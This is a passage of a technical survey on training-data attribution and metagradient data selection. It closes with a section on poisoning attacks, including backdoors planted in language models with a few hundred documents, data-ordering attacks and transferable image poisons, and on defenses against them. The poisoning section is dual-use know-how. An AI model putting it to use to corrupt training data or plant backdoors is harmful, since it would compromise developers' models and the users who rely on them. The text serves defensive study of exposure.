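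*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each example by how far it moves the model toward its final pretrained parameters, so no query is needed. By this measure, literature had more influence early in pretraining, and science and technical text had more later. The scores can be compared across all of pretraining, but they do not cover fine-tuning. They also count parameter changes that may not affect any behavior of interest.

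Reinforcement learning is harder to include. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) notes that most attribution work on language models covers pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The paper uses attribution within reinforcement learning to filter out model-written answers whose reasoning may be faulty. To extend attribution scores from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, researchers would also have to account for the model generating its own training data, since Rege showed that ignoring this can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

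The most direct evidence comes from changing the pretraining data and rerunning what follows. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a procedure that loads a checkpoint with its optimizer state, edits selected batches, and continues pretraining with the rest of the data in its original order. To measure an effect on a finished chatbot, a developer would then have to repeat every later training stage. Editing batches near the end of pretraining takes the least computation but can't show the effects of data the model saw much earlier.

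### When only the final model is available

People who have only the final model can still measure its current sensitivity to an example with the further-training comparison that Wei and colleagues proposed. If $\Delta\theta(D,\xi)$ is the change in the parameters from further training on dataset $D$ in random order $\xi$, the sensitivity to example $z_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\phi(\theta_T+\Delta\theta(D\setminus z_i,\xi))-\phi(\theta_T+\Delta\theta(D,\xi))\big].$$

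For example, if further training lowers the loss on a query from 2.00 to 1.80 with a training example and to 1.83 without it, the sensitivity to that example is 0.03.

Subtracting the result of the run with all the data is especially important when someone tests a fine-tuned model on pretraining data, because further training on that data pulls the model back toward its pretrained state. Wei and colleagues derive an influence formula that includes this movement:

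$$\text{change in parameters}\approx(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big(\nabla L(z_i,\theta_T)+\nabla^2L(z_i,\theta_T)\,\Delta\theta(D)\Big),$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss over $D$ and $\lambda$ is the damping. The usual formula leaves out the second term in the large brackets.

In the one-parameter example, further training on the pretraining data would eventually move the parameter from 5 back to 0, a change of −5. The point at 1 has a gradient of 4 and a curvature of 1, so the term in brackets is 4 − 5 = −1. With 100 points and no damping, the estimated change is −0.01, whereas the usual formula gives +0.04. The extra term corrects the sign, but the estimate is twice the point's actual effect on the fine-tuned model, which was −0.005. They differ because the formula estimates what would happen if pretraining resumed, while the actual effect depends on how much of the original shift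 remained after fine-tuning.

An outside auditor can estimate the actual effect more accurately if the developer has also published the pretrained model. The two-stage influence formula requires only the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters and the data from both stages, so Bao and colleagues could apply it to models that other people had trained.

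## Learning which training data to use

The derivative of a query with respect to the data weights helps explain a model's behavior, but a developer can also use it to improve the model. If the query is the average loss on a set of target examples, the derivative shows which training examples need more weight and which need less. The developer can then adjust the weights, retrain and repeat.

### Why one ranking isn't enough

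Scoring every training example once, keeping the highest-scoring ones and retraining would be simpler, but it can fail to lower the loss. Suppose a model's single parameter ends at the mean of its training points, 0, 4 and 8, and the loss is half the squared distance from that parameter to a target of 6. The mean is 4, so the loss is 2. Extra weight on the 8 would lower the loss fastest, so the 8 scores highest. But if we keep only the highest-scoring third of the data, the mean becomes 8 and the loss is still 2.

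Adding copies of the 8 one at a time works better. The mean moves to 5, then 5.6, then 6, and a fourth copy would overshoot the target. The 8's original score was correct when it was computed, but it became outdated as the model changed.

Metagradient descent, which Engstrom and colleagues introduced, therefore recalculates the scores after every change. With continuous data weights $w$, the loop is:

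1. Train a model with the current weights.
2. Compute the metagradient $g$ of the target loss with respect to the weights, for example with REPLAY.
3. Replace each weight $w_i$ with $\max(0,\, w_i - \alpha g_i)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the loss on separate validation examples no longer improves.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues compared this kind of loop with one-time rankings. They trained a small language model to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using 155,577 comparisons by users of the website Arena. The target was 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. On unseen comparisons of the same kind, the learned weights gave a lower loss (0.578) than the best ranking method, TRAK (0.619).

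Training on the unweighted data left a lot of room for improvement, since its loss of about 0.68 was barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives both answers a 50% chance. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from repeating the updates, because the ranking methods also used less accurate scores.

### Adding and removing whole examples

To choose a dataset, Engstrom and colleagues gave each candidate example a whole-number count $c_i$, the number of copies of it in the training data. One can't differentiate with respect to a whole number. Ordinary data weights don't solve this. An example with a count of zero is in no batch, so its weight has no effect and the derivative with respect to that weight is always zero.

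Their solution is to train on the current counts but add a little of every candidate at one step $k$. The loss at that step becomes

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_k} L(x_i,\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,L(x_i,\theta),$$

where the second sum covers all $n$ candidates. They compute the metagradient $g$ with respect to $z$ at $z=0$, so the extra term doesn't change the training run. A negative $g_i$ means that adding some of example $i$ at step $k$ would lower the target loss. The counts then change by

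$$c_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; c_i - m_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\big),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For example, if three candidates have counts of 1, 1 and 0, metagradients of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and $m$ values of 1, 0 and 1, their new counts are 0, 1 and 1. The first example leaves the dataset, and the third enters it.

Because the extra weights act only at step $k$, the backward pass can stop there. But the score then measures the value of a copy only at that step, so an example that helps mainly at another stage of training may get the wrong count.

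Engstrom and colleagues tested the method on DataComp, a competition in choosing training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The organizers fix the training procedure and measure the model's average score on 38 tests. At the smallest scale, the pool has 12.8 million image-caption pairs, and training takes 3,125 steps. The researchers set $k$ to 2,800, so the backward pass covered only the last 325 steps.

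Training on the whole pool scored 0.13, the previous best method's selection scored 0.18, and metagradient descent scored 0.22. Metagradient descent passed the earlier methods within a few updates and ran for roughly 40. Each training run takes $9.5\times10^{16}$ multiply-and-add operations, so 40 runs take about $4\times10^{18}$, not counting the work of computing the metagradients.

For 27 of the 38 tests, the target set contained separate examples from the same benchmark. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can adapt a dataset to known tests, but weaker evidence that the chosen data is better for other purposes.

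In a second test, they chose instruction-tuning data from a pool of 270,679 examples to train low-rank adapters on Gemma-2B. They compared the results with those from LESS, an earlier method that keeps the training examples whose gradients are most similar to the target examples' gradients. MMLU tests knowledge with exam questions, and BBH tests reasoning.

| Training data | MMLU accuracy | BBH accuracy |
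|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 42.5% | 36.7% |

The gain on BBH is about 14 correct answers out of 920, which could be due to chance. The MMLU gain is smaller in percentage points but more reliable, because that test has 18,721 questions.

Overfitting was a serious risk because the method adjusted 270,679 counts to suit 23 target examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU. As the updates continued, the gap between the loss on the target examples and on separate validation examples widened. The researchers computed each metagradient on a random half or quarter of the target set and used the validation examples to help decide which dataset to keep. Driss and colleagues had far more target examples, about one for every 23 training examples, compared with about one for every 12,000 in the BBH test.

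### Learning a rule that scores new data

A separate weight for each example is useless for data that arrives later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that computes the weight from the example's content. If $x_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that represents the example, the rule is

$$w_i = \log\big(1+\exp(a^\top x_i + b)\big),$$

which is always positive. By the chain rule, the metagradient for $a$ and $b$ is the sum of each example's metagradient times the derivative of its weight. The rule has only as many adjustable numbers as the list has entries, plus one, so it also has less freedom to overfit.

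Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a neural network as the rule. Their network, also called DataRater, has 50 million parameters and gives every text a score $s_i$. During its training, these scores set the weights within each batch:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}} e^{s_j}}.$$

The researchers trained eight language models, each with 400 million parameters, on the weighted batches. After every two updates, they measured the models' loss on held-out text and differentiated back through both updates to improve the DataRater. They restarted the language models from time to time so that the scores would suit different stages of training. They then used the trained DataRater to discard the lowest-scoring texts and trained new models on the rest.

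They tried this on three collections of text. The first, C4, is web text that its creators cleaned with hand-written rules, such as removing lines that don't end in punctuation. The second is a version of C4 without most of that cleaning, and the third is the Pile, the least filtered of the three. The table shows results for one-billion-parameter models before and after filtering. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

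| Training text | Share discarded | Loss on held-out text | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| Uncleaned C4 | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

In the best case, a filtered model matched the unfiltered one with 46.6% less computation, counting the computation used to score the texts. Training a DataRater took 58.4% as much computation as training one of the billion-parameter models, so at that rate the savings would exceed it by the second model. The scores also worked for models of other sizes, with filtering improving 73 of 84 results across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures.

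The saving is in computation, not data. Discarding 75% of the Pile means collecting four texts for every one the model trains on.

The gains mostly disappeared on C4, where simple rules had already removed much of the bad text. Those rules also raised HellaSwag scores far more than the DataRater did. The billion-parameter model scored 50.3% when trained on ordinary C4, but only 36.9% when trained on uncleaned C4 filtered by the DataRater. The choice of target probably explains much of this gap. Calian and colleagues trained each DataRater to lower the loss on more text from the same collection, so the target for uncleaned C4 was also uncleaned text.

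### Selection as optimal control

*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time to minimize a chosen total. Here the system is the model in training, the controls are the data weights, and the quantity to minimize is the target loss $J$ summed over all training steps. This sum favors data that helps the model learn quickly as well as reach a good final result.

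Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard theorem in the field, gives conditions that the best weights must satisfy. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, they involve a vector $\lambda$ that one computes backward through training:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t+1} - \eta H_t\lambda_{t+1} + \nabla J(\theta_t), \qquad \text{score}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda_{t+1}^\top\nabla L(x_i,\theta_t).$$

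Without its last term, the first equation is the backward recursion that Hara and colleagues used for attribution. The last term is an extra gradient, which appears because every step's loss counts toward the total. An example scores highly if its gradients point in the same direction as $\lambda$, which means that training on it lowers the target loss over the rest of the run.

Taken literally, the conditions put all the weight on the single highest-scoring example. Gu and colleagues found this unstable, so they instead increase each example's weight in proportion to its score. To save computation, they make only one update, starting from equal weights. They repeat it over short stretches of training from several checkpoints of a small model and average the results. In practice, the method computes an averaged metagradient and never checks whether the resulting weights satisfy the conditions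 for an optimum.

They scored a sample of 0.2 billion tokens this way, then trained a 125-million-parameter model to predict the scores and applied it to about 50 billion tokens. The target was LIMA, a set of 1,030 high-quality instructions and responses. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text needed about half the computation to match one trained on text from an existing cleaning pipeline. The tests didn't include LIMA, so the gain wasn't just overfitting to the target examples. The result suggests that learned selection can still help after ordinary cleaning if the target represents what the developer wants. Gu and colleagues project similar benefits for models with about 400 billion parameters, but this is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

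### How far ahead to look

All these methods have to decide how much of the training run to differentiate through. Deng and colleagues make this choice explicit with a number $K$. At each step $t$, their method draws a batch of candidates, estimates how each would affect the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. The score is

$$\nabla L(z_{\text{val}},\theta_t)^\top\,\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z),$$

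where $\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the estimated parameter shift from leaving candidate $z$ out of step $t$, calculated with AdamW-influence. A positive score means that leaving the candidate out would raise the loss.

Setting $K=0$ counts only the immediate effect. Suppose candidate A lowers the loss by 1 now, but each later step halves that effect, while candidate B lowers the loss by 0.3 permanently. With $K=0$ the method selects A, and with $K=2$ it selects B, because A's effect has shrunk to 0.25. The largest $K$ covers the rest of training. Online selection can't use a $K$ that large, so the offline version scores the data using a completed run and then retrains on the chosen examples.

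Deng and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of the instruction dataset Tulu 3. The target was TyDi QA, a question-answering test, and 16 examples guided the selection. The online AdamW method used $K=2$. The table gives perplexity on the full test set. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Selection method | All parameters, keep 50% | All parameters, keep 80% | Adapters, keep 50% | Adapters, keep 80% |
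|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online selection with AdamW-influence did best in every column of the table, but when it kept 80% of the candidates, its lead over the offline version was within the reported variation between runs. The table also has no result for choosing examples at random, so it doesn't show how much selection helped.

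The best $K$ depended on the learning rate. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, it was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Deng and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, which builds up more slowly at a lower learning rate. Since 25 was the largest value they tried, the best $K$ at the lowest rate may be higher.

Approximation error probably explains only part of online selection's success. Online scores come from the model's current state, while offline scores come from an earlier run on different data and may be out of date. The two methods differ in both their horizon and how current their scores are, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

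Other experiments have given mixed results for very short horizons. Calian and colleagues differentiated through one, two, four and eight updates, and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) also trains a scoring network by looking one step ahead, and avoids second derivatives by comparing training losses at two slightly shifted sets of parameters. But Driss and colleagues got much worse results when they differentiated through single steps. They got good results by updating the weights once per run, or after each tenth or twentieth of a run. The shorter intervals give 10 or 20 updates for about the computation of one full run.

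These methods use the scores differently. Deng and colleagues choose examples for the current step and then score a new batch, so each score only needs to be accurate briefly. Driss and colleagues learn weights that apply throughout training, where a short-term effect can be misleading. They also use exact metagradients, which avoid some of the approximation errors that build up in AdamW-influence. The DataRater's scores also apply throughout training, which makes it harder to explain. But it learns from eight models at many stages, which may average out some short-term effects.

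### Choosing what to collect next

Selection can't help if the pool lacks the right data, and in robotics every new example takes human time. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect for a robot that learns by imitation. The researchers could record only a few demonstrations in the setting where the robot had to work, so most of its training data came from other rooms.

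First, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, proposes tasks that might provide useful practice. After people or scripts have recorded a few demonstrations of each, the procedure is:

1. Train the robot's control model on all the demonstrations so far.
2. Use MAGIC to estimate how extra weight on each demonstration would change the loss on the target demonstrations.
3. Average the scores for each task, and collect a small batch from the task with the best average.
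4. Repeat with the enlarged dataset, and occasionally ask for new task proposals based on the current ranking.

Dass and colleagues recalculate the scores after every batch because a useful task becomes less valuable once the robot has enough examples of it. MAGIC usually has to follow only 50 to 100 training steps after a warm-up, so it avoids the very long backward passes that overflowed for Lee and colleagues.

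In simulation, GUILD matched or beat every other automated method on three target tasks, with an average success rate of 64.9%. It also beat the average of eight roboticists who planned their own data collection, though some did better on individual tasks. On four tasks with a real robot, it improved average performance by about 25% over collecting data evenly from the proposed tasks. Each real-world result comes from only 20 attempts, so differences on single tasks are uncertain.

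A robot trained on the data GUILD selected from a fixed collection of 49 real-world tasks did better than one trained on the whole collection, even though the collection included data from the target environment.

The scores didn't always predict success. Across datasets collected by different methods, the rank correlation between a dataset's average score and the robot's success rate was 0.75 and 0.78 for two simulated tasks, but −0.23 for the third, where success rates varied little. The loss on a few target demonstrations (just three for one of the simulated tasks) is only a proxy for success, and the procedure can overfit to it.

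Scoring took 10 to 15 minutes per round on four graphics processors, while collecting a batch with the real robot took 15 to 30 minutes, so the metagradients were practical to compute. The quality of the proposals was a bigger limitation, since MAGIC can score only tasks that already have demonstrations. When Dass and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5.2 to generate proposals, the success rate fell from 69.6% to 52.2% on one simulated task and rose from 56.9% to 63.8% on another.

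## Measuring exposure to poisoned training data

Developers can use metagradients to improve training data, but attackers can also use them to poison it. Poisoning means adding, altering or deleting training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy. Others want to change its prediction for one chosen input without affecting the rest, or to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing reveals a large drop in accuracy, but it won't reveal a single changed prediction or a backdoor unless someone tests the right input.

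### From scoring an example to changing it

Replacing an example $z$ with another version $z'$ amounts to removing $z$ and adding $z'$ in its place. Koh and Liang used this to extend the classical formula to altered examples, and the same reasoning works for unrolled differentiation. If $u$ is the vector that the backward pass has carried to step $s$, then

$$\text{change in query} \approx \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,u^\top\big[\nabla L(z,\theta_s) - \nabla L(z',\theta_s)\big].$$

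In the three-point example, with the points in the order 2, 4, 6, changing the 4 to a 5 changes the gradient at that step from −3 to −4. Since $u$ is 0.5 at that step, the formula predicts that the final parameter rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The final parameter does rise by that amount, from 4.25 to 4.5.

For an image, the derivative of this expression with respect to the pixels shows which small changes would affect the query most. Text changes in whole words, but the formula can still compare any two versions of a document. The influence function already estimates the effect of deletion, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that almost all research on poisoning covers insertion or substitution.

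A developer could use these estimates to see which contributors have the most influence over a given behavior. But an attacker can recalculate the derivative after each change to the data, as metagradient descent does, and eventually alter the data so much that the original derivative is no longer accurate. Measuring exposure therefore also requires training on altered data.

### Early attacks on small models

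Early gradient-based attacks, like the classical formula, relied on the assumption that training reached an optimum. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues instead differentiated through the training updates. They ran gradient descent backward to recover earlier parameters.

On a spam-filtering task with 100 clean training emails, poisoned examples making up about 15% of the data raised the error rate of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and the error rate of a small neural network to 25%. On handwritten digits, less than 6% poisoned data nearly doubled the overall error of a logistic regression. In a more selective attack, less than 4% poisoned data raised the share of 8s that were misread from about 20% to 50%.

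These attackers knew the training data and the learning algorithm. When they prepared examples for the wrong algorithm, the results depended on how similar it was to the one under attack. Examples prepared for one linear classifier worked about as well on another, but less well on the neural network. Examples prepared for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network.

Ten poisoned examples designed for the convolutional network, alongside 1,000 clean ones, also didn't significantly change its error, while the same number raised a logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but they had run only a small test.

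### Attacks that survive a new training run

Someone who posts altered images online can't know the initial parameters or batch order of a model that later trains on them. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) altered training images to make a victim's model misclassify one chosen test image. The changes were hard to see and left the labels correct. Images tuned to a single network failed on newly initialized ones, so the team averaged the images' effect over many partly trained networks, unrolling only a few training steps from each.

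When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker also had, altering about 25 of 50,000 images (0.05%) was enough for every attack to succeed. When the victim trained from scratch with new random seeds, attacks that altered 1% of the images succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and classes. Overall accuracy barely changed unless the attacker altered 10% of the data.

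The attack sometimes worked less well when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture. Images prepared on a ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, but images prepared on a VGG13 did much worse on a ResNet20. On Google's commercial training service, which hides its architecture and settings, altering 0.5% of the data succeeded more than 15% of the time. The attacker had the rest of the training set in these tests.

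Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy proved harder. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) introduced Gradient Canceling, which starts from parameters that perform badly and constructs poisoned data so that the training gradients cancel out at those parameters. But this doesn't guarantee that training will reach them.

Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to follow the actual training run. They repeatedly adjusted 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), including their labels, to raise the loss on validation images. Test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1%, whereas an earlier method, Gradient Canceling, lowered it only to 91.2%. Gradient Canceling had done more damage in its original tests, which allowed pixel values that no real image could have.

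The metagradient attacker knew the training data and procedure but not the initialization or data order, because every update to the poisoned images used a newly initialized model and a fresh shuffle. The training procedure was also metasmooth, which a real victim's probably wouldn't be. When the researchers trained a standard version on the same poisoned images, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about three quarters of the effect remained. The two versions were closely related networks, so this is weak evidence about how well the attack would work on an unrelated architecture.

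In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) altered even less data and used a damped influence function instead of unrolling. Changing 100 of 45,000 images raised how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer from 10% to 37%. But they retrained only the last of ten epochs, starting from the original model's checkpoint, so the attack didn't have to work from a new initialization. The attack transferred weakly and unevenly between two architectures.

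### Why poisons transfer when rankings don't

Poisoned images work under new random seeds, even though the influence rankings of ordinary text blocks hardly carry over. This is probably partly because an attacker can choose changes that have similar effects in many runs.

Suppose an example's effect has a part common to all runs and a part specific to one run, and the common part accounts for 5% of the variance, so scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05. If the total variance is 1, the common part is typically 0.22 for a single example and the run-specific part is 0.97. If an attacker makes the common parts of 1,000 examples point the same way, they add up to about 220. The run-specific parts point in random directions, so they add up to only about 31.

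Groups of natural documents can also have stable effects. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC to score 236 training documents, about half of them Wikipedia edits related to animal welfare advocacy. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits under each of five training orders. For general questions about the same subjects, those edits were no more influential than expected by chance. A coordinated group of contributions may therefore be harmful even when the rankings of individual documents transfer poorly.

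### Harm from reordering clean data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker can damage a model by changing the order of its training data, without changing any example. The attacker needs control over the software or storage that supplies the batches, but no prior knowledge of the model or data. The attacker trains a second, simpler model on the same batches and uses its losses to decide the order.

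The table gives the best test accuracy that models reached under four harmful orderings. AG News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples rearranged among batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

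Reordering whole batches did essentially no harm on the news articles. Rearranging individual examples did much more. The figures in the last column understate this harm because those models did best in the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing. The image classifiers then fell to near-random guessing. In another test, an attack during a single epoch set back training for more than 90 epochs.

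Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only natural images, by choosing batches whose gradients resembled those of poisoned ones. With access to the victim's model, one trigger worked 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. Without that access, the same trigger worked 56% of the time, and another, made of nine white lines, worked 18%. This attack repeats some examples and omits others, so it changes the mix of data as well as the order.

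### Poisoning language models

Attackers can poison a language model without using gradients. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which trained in a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to install the backdoor, and 100 were too few. The documents were scattered at random through the training data and the result held over three seeds, so the attacker didn't need to know the initialization or data order.

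The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Measuring risk by percentage would therefore wrongly suggest that the largest model was about 20 times safer. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. More complicated behaviors might require more poisoned data.

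A backdoor's success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with three kinds of backdoor. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across different selections of the same number of poisoned examples. A developer who tests only random selections can therefore badly underestimate the worst case.

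Influence scores were a poor way to find that worst case. Given 1,500 fine-tuning runs per task, the strongest score-based method reached an average success rate of 56%, no better than the best random selection. A model trained to predict how well a whole set would work reached 77%. In a separate test, expanding the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 raised the scores of the sets that the score-based method found but lowered their actual success from 36% to 16%.

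The effects of poisoned examples don't add up. In one task, a set of four different examples succeeded 76% of the time, while four copies of the best single example never succeeded. The score-based methods in the main comparison didn't follow the training run, but even MAGIC's exact derivative would miss interactions between examples.

The attack doesn't depend on exact knowledge of the model, either. Muhamed and colleagues tried the sets chosen for Llama on nine other models. For two of the backdoors, the sets beat random selections on six of the nine models, and for the third they did so on four. The researchers also poisoned a trillion-parameter model through a fine-tuning service, without access to the model's gradients.

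Gradient-guided edits to existing text look less reliable so far. In small language experiments, Rosser and colleagues had the most success strengthening behavior the model had already learned and struggled when the model was confident in a different answer.

### How well defenses work

Keeping the random seed secret takes no extra work, but it didn't stop MetaPoison or the metagradient attack, which didn't need it. Random crops and flips, which are already common in image training, reduced MetaPoison's success somewhat, as did large changes to the learning rate or batch size.

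In Shumailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, drawing new random batches every epoch reduced the accuracy lost to reordering whole batches from 10–15 percentage points to less than 2, but rearranging individual examples still did severe damage. A log of batch indices would reveal repeated or missing examples. To detect a simple reordering, which neither repeats nor omits examples, a developer would have to compare the log with the order that the random seed should have produced. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from.

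Adding clean data doesn't reliably protect a model from poisoning. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, their attacks stopped working under training that used the whole dataset at every step, but with ordinary small batches, attack success still reached 71% on some seeds. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model gradually weakened when they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The speed of this decline varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through training. They didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning.

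Filters that look for toxic or garbled text can miss altered examples that don't resemble the behavior they cause. *Delta-Influence* reports that the attribution methods EK-FAC and TRAK also often fail to identify the poisoned examples responsible for a behavior, and that unlearning methods struggle when only a few of those examples are known. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) fine-tunes on the suspect data, then computes influence scores for every example against 1,000 clean documents. It uses the scores only to make a shortlist, and checks the content of the shortlisted examples before trying to remove the poison's effect from the model.

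Other defenses act during training. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) proposes constraining gradients, because examples meant to lower accuracy tend to produce large gradients that oppose those of clean data. *HINT* (2023) uses the attacker's derivative to choose protective noise for the training examples.

Huang and colleagues recommend limiting how much of the training data comes from any one source. For language models, the limit should probably be a number of documents instead of a percentage, since 0.1% of a billion documents is still a million.

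Developers can test a large model's exposure without hundreds of full-scale runs. Muhamed and colleagues learned which sets were dangerous from about 1,500 small fine-tuning runs per task, then tested about ten sets at full scale. The worst sets they found succeeded 58% to 80% of the time, compared with averages of 20% to 34% for random sets. Results varied between seeds, so a developer would need to repeat the final tests with several seeds before treating a low success rate as reassuring.
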